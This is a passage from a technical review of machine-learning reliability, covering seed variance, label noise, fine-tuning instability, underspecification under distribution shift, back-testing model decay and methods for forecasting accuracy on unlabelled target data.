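Few teams can collect six new datasets. A common substitute is the bootstrap, which draws examples from the existing training set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Each new set contains about 63% of the original's distinct examples, so the bootstrap only approximates collecting new data. Teams have to set the test examples aside first, or copies of the same example could end up in both the training and test sets.

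Using one seed for everything makes it impossible to separate the sources of variation. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), for example, uses a single seed to determine which labels are wrong, which random subset the network trains on, its initial weights and the batch order. The resulting standard deviation is useful as a measure of total variation, but a developer can't tell from it whether to fix the labels, collect more data or repeat the training.

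Prastalo and Jablonka provide indirect evidence that the training sample affects predictions in chemistry. Averaging networks trained on different resamples made predictions more stable on each of three train/test splits. Averaging networks trained on the same data with different seeds did not do so consistently, which suggests that the instability came largely from the data.

### Less data and no augmentation

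A smaller training set doesn't necessarily lead to high variance between runs. Jordan removed a fixed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images in one experiment, and in another kept all the images but removed augmentation. Each change lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation as with less data.

Averaging the predictions of many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation but only to 89.8% with less data. Networks trained on the same small sample probably make more of the same mistakes, which averaging can't correct. Because every run used the same remaining images, the experiment measured only seed variance. Drawing a new 20% for each run would have added sampling variance. Jordan concludes that augmentation reduces variance, but the mechanism is unknown.

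### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning a large language model on a few hundred examples can produce much larger differences between seeds. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 800 medical questions from PubMedQA, with ten seeds each, and tested them on 200 more. They also fine-tuned the same models on about 7,500 maths problems from GSM8K.

| Model | PubMedQA accuracy and standard deviation | GSM8K accuracy and standard deviation |
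|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 72.60% ± 0.52 | 72.87% ± 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.58% ± 2.08 | 82.94% ± 0.35 |
| Ministral-14B | 67.90% ± 9.94 | 79.24% ± 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.05% ± 19.00 | 47.95% ± 0.74 |

Independent errors on 200 questions could produce a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so they cannot explain the two largest spreads. Both models with those spreads had at least one collapsed run. The two Qwen models had none on the same 800 examples, so a small dataset does not make collapse inevitable. The tasks differ in more than dataset size, so measuring the effect of size would require training on different amounts of data from the same task.

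The same study compared two runs of RoBERTa-large, a text classifier that can be as unstable as BERT-large, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their seed, but one reached 84.5% and the other 52.7%. The researchers split each batch into two random halves and compared their gradients. In the failed run, the gradients were small and pointed in opposing directions in 43.2% of the steps, so that the halves largely cancelled each other's updates, compared with 12.4% in the successful run. With only one pair of runs, the opposing gradients could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

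*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on the same task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. It found no seed that was better across tasks.

When results vary this much between seeds, it is hard to tell whether better data helped. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the standard deviation between seeds was about 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, a study would need about 21 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a 4.4-point difference, and about 102 for a 2-point difference.

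### Forecasts before full training

A team can check its labels before training. If experts relabel 200 random examples and find 14 errors, the estimated error rate is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. The errors also give a rough transition matrix. But ten classes allow 90 kinds of mistake, so 200 examples will leave most entries uncertain.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) points out that disagreement between two labellers often reflects real uncertainty about the example rather than a mistake. The paper's automatic method for finding wrong labels kept an F1 score of around 80% on medical images with 60–80% wrong labels. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged labels that are wrong. The result is less impressive with so many wrong labels, because flagging every label gives an F1 score of 89% when 80% of them are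 wrong.

Predicting accuracy from a label error rate requires knowing how much each error lowers accuracy. Khan and Misri had a second language model relabel their test messages, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. From their noise experiments, they estimated that the same error rate in the training labels would lower accuracy by 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were systematic. About half of the disagreements on multiple-choice questions involved the same wrong answer that the systematic noise used, so the true loss might lie in between. No one retrained the model on corrected labels to check the estimate.

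Zhang, Garg and colleagues found that the largest attention logit after 1,000 of 20,000 pre-training steps might help predict divergence. An attention logit is a number that determines how strongly the model connects two positions in the text. Settings with noisy data had some risk of divergence when the largest logit exceeded about 1,800, while for excessive learning rates on clean data the threshold was about 4,000. The thresholds also held for other model sizes, but they apply to a whole setting and can't identify which of its runs will fail. The earliest divergences began at around step 1,000, so this measurement would come too late to predict them.

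A learning curve forecasts the benefit of more data from training runs on small subsets. A common form is

error = e + a × f⁻ᵇ

where f is the fraction of the data, e is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and a and b set how quickly the error falls. Khan and Misri's accuracy rose from 74.3% with 143 messages to 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818. Their fitted curve levelled off at 99.9%, even though the second labeller agreed with only 96.5% of the test labels. They therefore don't trust it far beyond the data they had.

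Their results can also be used to test extrapolation over a shorter range. With e set to zero, a curve fitted to the five sizes up to 1,413 messages, about half of the data, predicts 86.6% for the full set, close to the measured 86.9%. A curve fitted only to the three sizes up to 564 messages, about a fifth of the data, predicts 84.2%, which is 2.7 points too low.

Every run lasted four epochs, so the smallest subsets also had fewer training steps. When the researchers trained on 143 messages for about as many steps as on the full set, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which was within the range of chance. A team that fits a learning curve should still decide in advance whether to hold the number of epochs or steps constant.

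*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used measures of task difficulty to predict how much fine-tuning data each of 30 tasks needs. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on seven amounts of data for each task, from 50 to 5,000 examples, and repeated the training with two more seeds to account for the random choice of examples.

These curves forecast average accuracy. A curve for the spread between runs would need many runs at each size, and Khan and Misri had only two at 564 messages and two at 1,413. The standard deviations were 1.6 and 0.7 points, but with only two runs each, the true values could be less than half as large or more than 30 times as large. The 1.6 points may also include sampling variance, because the paper describes choosing the messages with a seeded shuffle, even though it defines seed spread as variation between runs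 on the same messages.

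## The effect of distribution shift and concept drift

Even a large, correctly labeled training set doesn't specify how a model should treat inputs unlike any in the set. Several rules may fit the training data equally well, and the random seed can determine which one the model learns.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on test data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on shifted data.

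### Two cues that always agree in training

Suppose every cat in the training photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors. A simple classifier uses two cues, the animal's shape x₁ and the background x₂. Each cue is +1 if it suggests a cat and −1 if it suggests a dog. The classifier predicts "cat" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive.

The two cues have the same value in every training photograph, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference w₁ − w₂ never moves from its random starting value. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the usual loss for two classes is lowest when w₁ + w₂ = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Two runs with different starting weights then end like this:

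| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights for shape and background | 0.4 and −0.1 | −0.3 and 0.2 |
| Final weights | 1.72 and 1.22 | 1.22 and 1.72 |
| Score for a cat indoors | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Score for a cat outdoors | 0.5 (cat) | −0.5 (dog) |

Run A classifies all outdoor cats and indoor dogs correctly, while run B misclassifies all of them. A test set containing only indoor cats and outdoor dogs could not reveal this difference.

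The outcome changes if a tenth of the training photographs show the animal in the other setting, because the training data then also determine w₁ − w₂. Every run that trains for long enough ends with the same weights. Those weights may still rely partly on the background, for instance because the shape is often hard to make out. If they do, accuracy falls in every run when more cats are photographed outdoors. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Repeating the training would not expose it, because every run would give the same result.

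*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a way to test for shortcuts like this. It trains small networks similar to language models on 16,384 examples, then tests them on 2,048 examples where the shortcut and the true rule agree and 2,048 where they conflict. On its main tasks, it uses 30 seeds and reports the share of runs that get every conflicting example right in at least one check, with checks every 100 epochs over 15,000 epochs of training. A team that plans to release the final model should count only the last check, since a run could learn the rule and then lose it.

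### Repeated runs on shifted images

Jordan's 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, trained on ImageNet, provide the cleanest measurement. Jordan tested them on five sets of images and used the estimator described earlier to remove test-set noise.

| Test images | Standard deviation on the population (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
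| ObjectNet, familiar objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and cartoons | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

For this network, the shift from the validation set to sketches increased the standard deviation of accuracy more than sevenfold, but only to a quarter of a point. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across runs, two given runs have about a 0.6% chance of differing by more than a point on sketches.

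In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues had found larger spreads on damaged images. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds, and fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier with extensive pre-training, 30 times from the same checkpoint. The BiT runs were not strictly identical because they used three methods for setting the initial weights of the new layer. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation for each test, with the image damage at its highest level.

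| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

On 50,000 pixelated images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so nearly all of ResNet-50's 2.4-point standard deviation reflects real differences between runs. The best and worst of 50 such runs would typically be about 11 points apart. Extensive pre-training did not remove this variation, as BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast.

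Choosing the run with the best validation score would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy on the damaged images, and Jordan found an R² below 0.01 between validation accuracy and accuracy on each shifted set. Noise partly explains Jordan's result. Only about 8% of the variance in the validation scores comes from real differences between runs, so R² would stay below about 0.08 even if the underlying accuracies were perfectly correlated.

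Performance on one kind of shift predicts little about performance on another. The R² between sketches and ObjectNet was 0.001. The only stronger relationship was between sketches and ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, and its R² was just 0.14. A team therefore has to test on the particular shift it expects.

A new instrument is a common source of distribution shift in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a model in ten separate runs to detect diabetic eye disease and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' scores varied more on these 287 images than on the standard test set of 3,712, even after accounting for the different sample sizes (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital with that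 camera could not have used the standard test to distinguish between them.

### Repeated runs of language models

The best-known demonstration in language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the batch order and the initial weights of the final layer varied between runs.

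A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever it uses only words from the first. McCoy and colleagues tested for this with HANS, which includes many sentence pairs on which such crude rules fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
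| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The HANS rows cover only pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The first two rows show large differences between runs that tied on MNLI. But almost every run failed on passive sentences, so two or three runs would have been enough to find that problem. One test can contain both failures that vary between runs and failures that nearly all runs share, and an average over all its categories would hide the difference.

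Stronger models scored higher on HANS and, in one case, varied less between runs. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports 72.0% ± 2.0 on the whole of HANS for BERT-large and 80.0% ± 0.6 for RoBERTa-large, with three runs each. Both models still varied much more on HANS than on MNLI, where their standard deviations were below 0.1 points. For comparison, the results from McCoy and colleagues average about 57% on the whole of HANS, and a model that always followed the crude rules would score 50%.

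The seed can also affect bias. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others with similar test scores.

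*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found a similar effect in language models. It fine-tuned ten Pythia models at each of two sizes on facts about invented people, cities and countries. Models of the same size differed only in their pre-training seed. The test questions required combining two facts, and the training data contained both facts for each person tested but never the combination. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million. Van der Wal and colleagues had found two unstable pre-training runs at the larger size, which may partly explain its wider range.

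The paper also tested whether the differences came from pre-training. It trained one internal layer of the weakest 160-million-parameter model to resemble the same layer in a strong model. The score rose to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control method that didn't use the strong model, and all four treated runs beat every control run. This is good evidence that the models learned different internal features in pre-training, and that those features affected how they handled the new questions.

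Safety tests also involve distribution shift for a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times per setting with different seeds. In the most variable setting, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so one run would have been enough to detect the problem but not to measure its size. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how much scores vary across seeds in current large models.

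### Studies that found little extra spread

Shift doesn't always make runs disagree much more. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on data like the training set. These averages exclude two datasets whose shifted scores are noisier because they come from small subgroups. The paper suggests that the difference is small because its training sets combine several sources, such as several hospitals, and its models were selected with the help of shifted validation data. A rule that works in only one hospital fits such a training set badly.

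*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) retrained five kinds of model on three tabular datasets, with three seeds each. The 95% intervals for accuracy overlapped, with a few exceptions, nearly all on shifted data. Three seeds would usually miss a rare bad run, but they should have been enough to show a spread like the one on HANS.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on ObjectNet largely follows accuracy on ImageNet across models. This is compatible with the weak correlations among identical training runs. A classifier with 85% accuracy is usually better on shifted data than one with 65%, but the difference between two runs that score 75.9% and 76.0% is mostly noise.

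### Possible causes of the extra variance

Jordan's main text calls the cause of the extra variance unknown, but the appendix presents the ImageNet results as support for a theory from Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They analysed logistic regression, the kind of model in the cat-and-dog example, when the training inputs vary in only some directions. With a suitable learning rate, they prove, training ends at

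final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to the training data)

The first term depends only on the training data. For the cats and dogs, w* gives each cue a weight of 1.47. The second term adds 0.25 to one weight and subtracts 0.25 from the other, and the initial weights determine which one increases.

The theory implies that the seed matters only for out-of-support shifts, which contain inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training data. For example, if all the training photographs show daytime, night-time photographs are out of support. An in-support shift changes only how common the familiar inputs are.

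Jordan's results fit this, since the variance on sketches was 13 times that on ImageNet-V2. But ImageNet-V2 was designed to match ImageNet, so it is hardly a shift. A better test would compare an in-support and an out-of-support shift that lower accuracy by similar amounts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two types and found that pre-training improved accuracy on out-of-support shifts but made almost no difference on in-support ones. That supports their account of initial weights, but they measured average accuracy, not the spread between runs.

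The theorem can't be the whole explanation for deep networks. In logistic regression, batch order has no effect on the directions missing from the training data. In a deep network, as the one-bit experiment showed, any small early difference can lead to a different model, which may also treat new inputs differently. To test this directly, an experiment could fix the initial weights, vary only the batch order and measure the population variance on shifted data.

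McCoy and colleagues instead attribute the differences to the loss having many low points, which they suggest training is equally likely to reach. This explains how runs can differ, but not why they differ more on shifted data. Combining the two ideas explains more, because the training data constrain models at different low points to agree on familiar inputs but not on others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in next-token prediction. Models with different seeds agreed less reliably on rare tokens, for which the training data contain less evidence, than on common ones.

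The BiT results show that the difficulty of shifted inputs doesn't fully explain the variation between models. When inputs are harder, more predictions are close to ties, so small differences between models change more of them. But on four of the tests, BiT's accuracy was similar, between 46% and 56%, while the standard deviation ranged from 0.5 points on ObjectNet to 1.9 on changed contrast.

Extra population variance also requires errors to occur together. Changing the contrast alters every image similarly, so a model whose features are not robust to the change will misclassify many images at once. ObjectNet varies the setting from image to image, so a model's weaknesses are more likely to cancel out. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the figures.

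### Back-testing accuracy over time

A good fit to past data also does not guarantee accurate predictions. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person is infectious. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. The model's equations give a peak of 23% of the population infected at once in the first case and 40% in the second.

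With labelled data from the past, a team can measure how its models would have aged. This is called back-testing:

1. Choose a past cut-off date. Train and tune the model using only the inputs and labels that were available by then. Labels often arrive late: a bank may wait a year to learn whether a customer repaid a loan.
2. Measure accuracy on held-out examples from just before the cut-off.
3. Without retraining, measure accuracy in each later period separately.
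4. Repeat with several seeds and several cut-off dates, using the same length of training history each time.
5. Line up the results by the age of the model, and plot the average fall in accuracy with its spread across seeds and cut-off dates.

A random split would hide the decay in performance over time, because the model could train on examples newer than those in its test set. Wild-Time (2022), a benchmark of real images, text and medical records split by date, found that performance fell on later data. TESSERACT (2019), a framework for testing malware detectors, found that unrealistic splits had inflated published results.

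The invented results below show the mean accuracy and standard deviation of five seeds for each cut-off date.

| Cut-off date | Before the cut-off | 1–3 months later | 4–6 months later | 7–9 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 92.0% ± 0.2 | 91.0% ± 0.2 | 90.1% ± 0.3 | 89.0% ± 0.4 |
| 1 April 2024 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 91.5% ± 0.2 | 90.3% ± 0.3 | 89.4% ± 0.5 |
| 1 July 2024 | 91.8% ± 0.2 | 90.8% ± 0.3 | 90.0% ± 0.3 | 84.2% ± 1.1 |
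| 1 October 2024 | 92.2% ± 0.2 | 91.1% ± 0.2 | 85.3% ± 1.0 | 84.4% ± 1.2 |

In the first two rows, accuracy falls by about one point per quarter. This could be because the models are ageing or because each quarter is harder than the last. The team can separate these explanations by comparing models of different ages on the same quarter. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly distinguishes training once and testing on later data from keeping the test data fixed while adding newer training data. On the same data from July to September 2024, the January model scored 89.0%, the April model 90.3% and the July model 90.8%. The older models therefore did worse because their training data were out of date.

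On 1 January 2025, the first two rows are complete. Both show a fall of 3.0 points after seven to nine months, so the team forecasts 88.8% for the July model in the coming quarter, but the result is 84.2%. The October model also drops sharply in that quarter, although it is three months younger. This points to a sudden change in the data in early 2025 rather than faster ageing.

### When past decay is a good guide

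Past decay is most useful for forecasting when the change is gradual, has the same cause as before and has affected models from different cut-off dates by similar amounts. The school portraits that Holzinger and Colletti used are a plausible case, because hairstyles and clothes usually change over years. The forecast should also stay within the model ages already tested, because a fall of one point per quarter over nine months does not show what happens after two years.

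Seasonal data need at least a full year of cut-off dates, or the team may mistake a difficult December for ageing.

The forecast fails when a change has no precedent in the past data, such as a new camera, a change in the law or a new definition of a label. Malware is especially hard to forecast because attackers can change their methods in response to the detector.

Extra seeds do not help estimate the chance of a sudden change, because every seed is run on the same history. If none of 12 past quarters contained a sudden change, the formula for failed runs gives an upper limit of about 22% on the chance of one next quarter. Even this limit assumes that quarters are independent and the future resembles the past.

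After a sudden change, averaging old and new results can mislead. In the table, the four models' results fell by 3.0, 3.0, 7.6 and 7.8 points after seven to nine months. The average of 5.4 doesn't describe any of them, so the team would do better to plot the periods before and after the change separately.

Concept drift can lower accuracy without widening the spread in accuracy across training runs. Suppose the correct label reverses for 3% of the inputs in a two-class task, independently of which inputs the model gets wrong. A model with 92% accuracy then falls to 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.03 = 89.5%, and so does every other run with the same accuracy. Retraining would help only if the training labels followed the new rule.

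A team that uses a decay forecast therefore still needs some new labels. If it labels 400 random examples a month, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 1.5 points. The team could then notice a fall like the one in early 2025 within a month or two, but would need much longer to confirm ordinary decay of one point per quarter.

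## Forecasting accuracy on unlabelled data from confidence and reweighting

Back-testing needs past labels, which may not exist for a new hospital or camera. The team must then forecast the trained model's accuracy on the target data using the model, held-out labelled source data and unlabelled target data. None of the methods below needs a second training run of that model, although some rely on other models. The next section covers methods that compare repeated runs.

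### Two explanations for the same inputs

Any such forecast needs an assumption about the shift, as the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels showed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Two plausible assumptions can lead to different forecasts. For example, a clinic might use a classifier that predicts flu for every patient with a cough and no flu for everyone else. The classifier is right for 80% of 900 labelled patients. In the next 900 patients, who have no labels yet, the share with a cough rises from 40% to 60%.

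An example of label shift is a flu epidemic that doubles the number of flu patients while the share of them who cough stays at 80%. Covariate shift would occur if a clinic started sending many patients without a cough to a telephone service, while two thirds of coughing patients still had flu.

| Patients | Source data | Target data in an epidemic | Target data with a telephone service |
|---|---|---|---|
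| Cough, flu | 240 | 480 | 360 |
| Cough, no flu | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| No cough, flu | 60 | 120 | 40 |
| No cough, no flu | 480 | 240 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 75.6% |

In both cases, 540 of the new patients have a cough and 360 don't. The inputs are identical, so no calculation on them can show which accuracy is correct, however many patients the clinic sees.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose two labelling rules fit everything the team knows but give different label probabilities for some target inputs. For each of those inputs, the classifier that Garg and colleagues construct predicts a class that is less likely under the first rule than under the second. Its error is higher under the first rule, so a method that returns one forecast must be wrong under at least one of the rules. A method can be right for every possible classifier only if its assumption about the shift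 rules out all but one labelling rule.

The two explanations may still give the same accuracy for a particular classifier. If half the source patients had flu, and the same 80% of flu patients and 20% of the others coughed, both explanations would give an accuracy of 80%. Garg and colleagues state that in a similar example with two bell-shaped classes, covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier. That claim is too strong and results from a sign error in their calculation, but the general proof doesn't depend on it.

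### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest of these is its confidence in its prediction. Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the labelled source examples and record its confidence in each prediction.
2. Count the errors and choose a threshold with the same number of examples below it. With 100 errors in 1,000 examples, the 100 least confident predictions fall below the threshold.
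3. Run the model on the target data and count the predictions below the same threshold. If 230 of 1,000 fall below it, the forecast error is 23% and the forecast accuracy is 77%.

Some of the predictions below the threshold can be correct. If 60 of the 100 are errors, there are 40 more errors above the threshold, which cancel out the 40 correct predictions below it. Because the target data has no labels, the method assumes that high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct predictions also cancel out there.

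The forecast is too high when the model is more overconfident on the target data than on the source data. Suppose that 150 of the 230 target predictions below the threshold are wrong and 80 are correct. The forecast of 77% is right if there are also 80 errors above the threshold. If there are 180 errors above it instead, the true accuracy is 67%, so the forecast is ten points too high. Overconfidence that affects both datasets equally doesn't distort the forecast, because the threshold rises with the confidences. Concept drift is harder to handle because a new labelling rule doesn't change the confidences, so the forecast stays the same.

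Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a setting much like the earlier example of cats and dogs, with one reliable cue and one misleading cue, such as the background. If the shift changes only how often the background is misleading, the same threshold stays correct. If the reliable cue also becomes weaker, the forecast can be too high.

The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses the average confidence on the target data as the forecast. The second, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. For example, if accuracy on the source data is 90% and average confidence falls from 95% on the source data to 88% on the target data, the first method forecasts 88% and the second forecasts 83%. The table gives the average distance between forecast and true accuracy, in percentage points. For all three methods,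 they first rescaled the model's scores so that its confidence matched its accuracy on the source data.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts such as newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificially damaged images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
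| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes are the same but the target images show kinds of animal or object absent from training, as when a classifier is trained to recognise "dog" from some breeds and tested on others. Average thresholded confidence still did best, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most release decisions.

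The small errors in the other rows may not carry over to another model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested the same method on damaged CIFAR-10 images and found an average error of about 14 points instead of 3.9. They included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. A team should therefore measure the error for its own model on shifted data that it has labels for.

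### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates target accuracy by giving more weight to labelled source examples that resemble the target data. The weight of an input x is the density ratio

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

which is how many times as common x is in the target data as in the source data. The forecast error is the average, over the source examples, of w(x) multiplied by 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. This is valid under covariate shift, because if the correct labels for x are unchanged, the model's error rate on x is unchanged too. Every kind of target input must also occur in the source data, or there is nothing to reweight.

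Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled photographs from a road camera, and the target photographs include more taken at night and in the rain:

| Conditions | Source photographs | Source share | Target share | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 600 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Day, rain | 200 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 90% |
| Night, dry | 150 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 80% |
| Night, rain | 50 | 5% | 20% | 4 | 60% |

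Accuracy on the source data is 90%. With the target shares, the forecast is

0.30 × 95% + 0.20 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% = 82.5%

The forecast is wrong if conditions within a cell have changed, for example if rain at night is now much heavier.

A few very large weights make the forecast unreliable. If only five of the 50 night photographs in the source data showed rain, each of those five would have a weight of 40, and one more error among them would lower the forecast by four percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much information is left after weighting. It is about 571 for the weights in the table but only about 113 with five rainy night photographs, although both sets contain 1,000 examples. Capping the weights at 5 would reduce the variance, but rainy nights would then count for only 3% of the forecast instead of 20%, so the forecast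 would probably be too high.

Real images don't fall into four cells, but one way to estimate their weights is to train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the target data, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). When the two datasets look very different, the classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and a few unusual source examples receive nearly all the weight.

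Label shift needs different weights, based on how common each class is in the source and new data. In the clinic, 80% of flu patients and 20% of the others cough. If 60% of the new patients cough and a share π of them all has flu, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.6. This gives π = 2/3, compared with 1/3 in the source data, so flu patients get a weight of 2 and other patients get 0.5. The forecast accuracy is then 80%, compared with 75.6% using the weights for covariate shift. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, and the team has to find out what changed at the clinic to decide which assumption fits.

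### Matching averages instead of densities

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the density ratio. Their method divides the values of every input feature, and of the model's own prediction, into ten bins. It then finds weights that give each bin the same share as in the target data, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. If Φ(x) records which bins an example falls into, its weight is proportional to

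exp(ξ · Φ(x))

where ξ contains one adjustable number per bin. Keeping the weights nearly equal prevents a few examples from dominating the forecast.

The method assumes that some model would do well on both source and target data, and that the bins capture the inputs on which possible models disagree. Matching only averages can miss differences between the two datasets. For example, source inputs at −1 and +1 have the same average as target inputs at −2 and +2, but no input occurs in both sets.

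Even if the bins capture every disagreement, the guarantee can allow a large error in the forecast, up to the sum of the best shared model's errors on the reweighted source data and on the target data. In the clinic example, matching the share of coughs gives a forecast of 75.6%, which is 4.4 points too low during an epidemic, while the guarantee allows an error of up to 44 points.

The researchers tested the method on tabular data, with decision-tree models instead of neural networks. They measured the model's error as the average distance between its predicted probability and the correct label of 0 or 1, and sorted the shifts into four groups by how much this error changed. When they split the data by one feature, the method's forecasts were off by an average of 0.7 to 1.4 points in the four groups, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for weights from a source-or-target classifier. When they also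 changed how common the labels were, the method's forecasts were off by 3.1 to 6.4 points, compared with 9.8 to 24.9 for the classifier weights. These are large improvements, but the researchers leave images and deep networks to future work.

### The variety of predictions

A model can be confident and wrong if it puts almost every target image in the same few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with dispersity, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Its best measure overall is the normalised nuclear norm of a table of predicted probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure its strength along independent directions. Dividing it by √(min(n, k) × n), for n inputs and k classes, keeps the score at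 or below 1.

For four images and two classes, the score is 1 if the model is certain that two are cats and two are dogs. It is 0.71 if the model is certain that all four are cats, and 0.5 if every prediction is 50–50. But if all four really are cats, the score is still only 0.71 even though every prediction is correct.

Instead of using labels, the method therefore assumes that the target classes are reasonably balanced. Deng and colleagues find that it still works with moderate imbalance but warn about severe imbalance, which is normal in medical screening.

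A comparison of 12 measures scored each by how closely it followed true accuracy across many test sets, using R² instead of the forecast error in percentage points. Measures that combine confidence and dispersity generally did best. Average thresholded confidence did well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet images, but less well for some networks on photographs of birds and on images with 3D changes. Even when a measure has a high R², a team needs labelled shifted datasets to convert its value into an accuracy forecast, and has to assume that the same relation holds for the new data.

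### Borrowing a second opinion

Li and colleagues use CLIP, which matches images with text, to partly replace the missing labels. CLIP is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data for many uses. Their method adjusts CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the model under test and blends the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about an image. It then measures how well the tested model's probabilities agree with the blend. A threshold set on source data converts the agreement scores into an accuracy forecast, as in average thresholded confidence.

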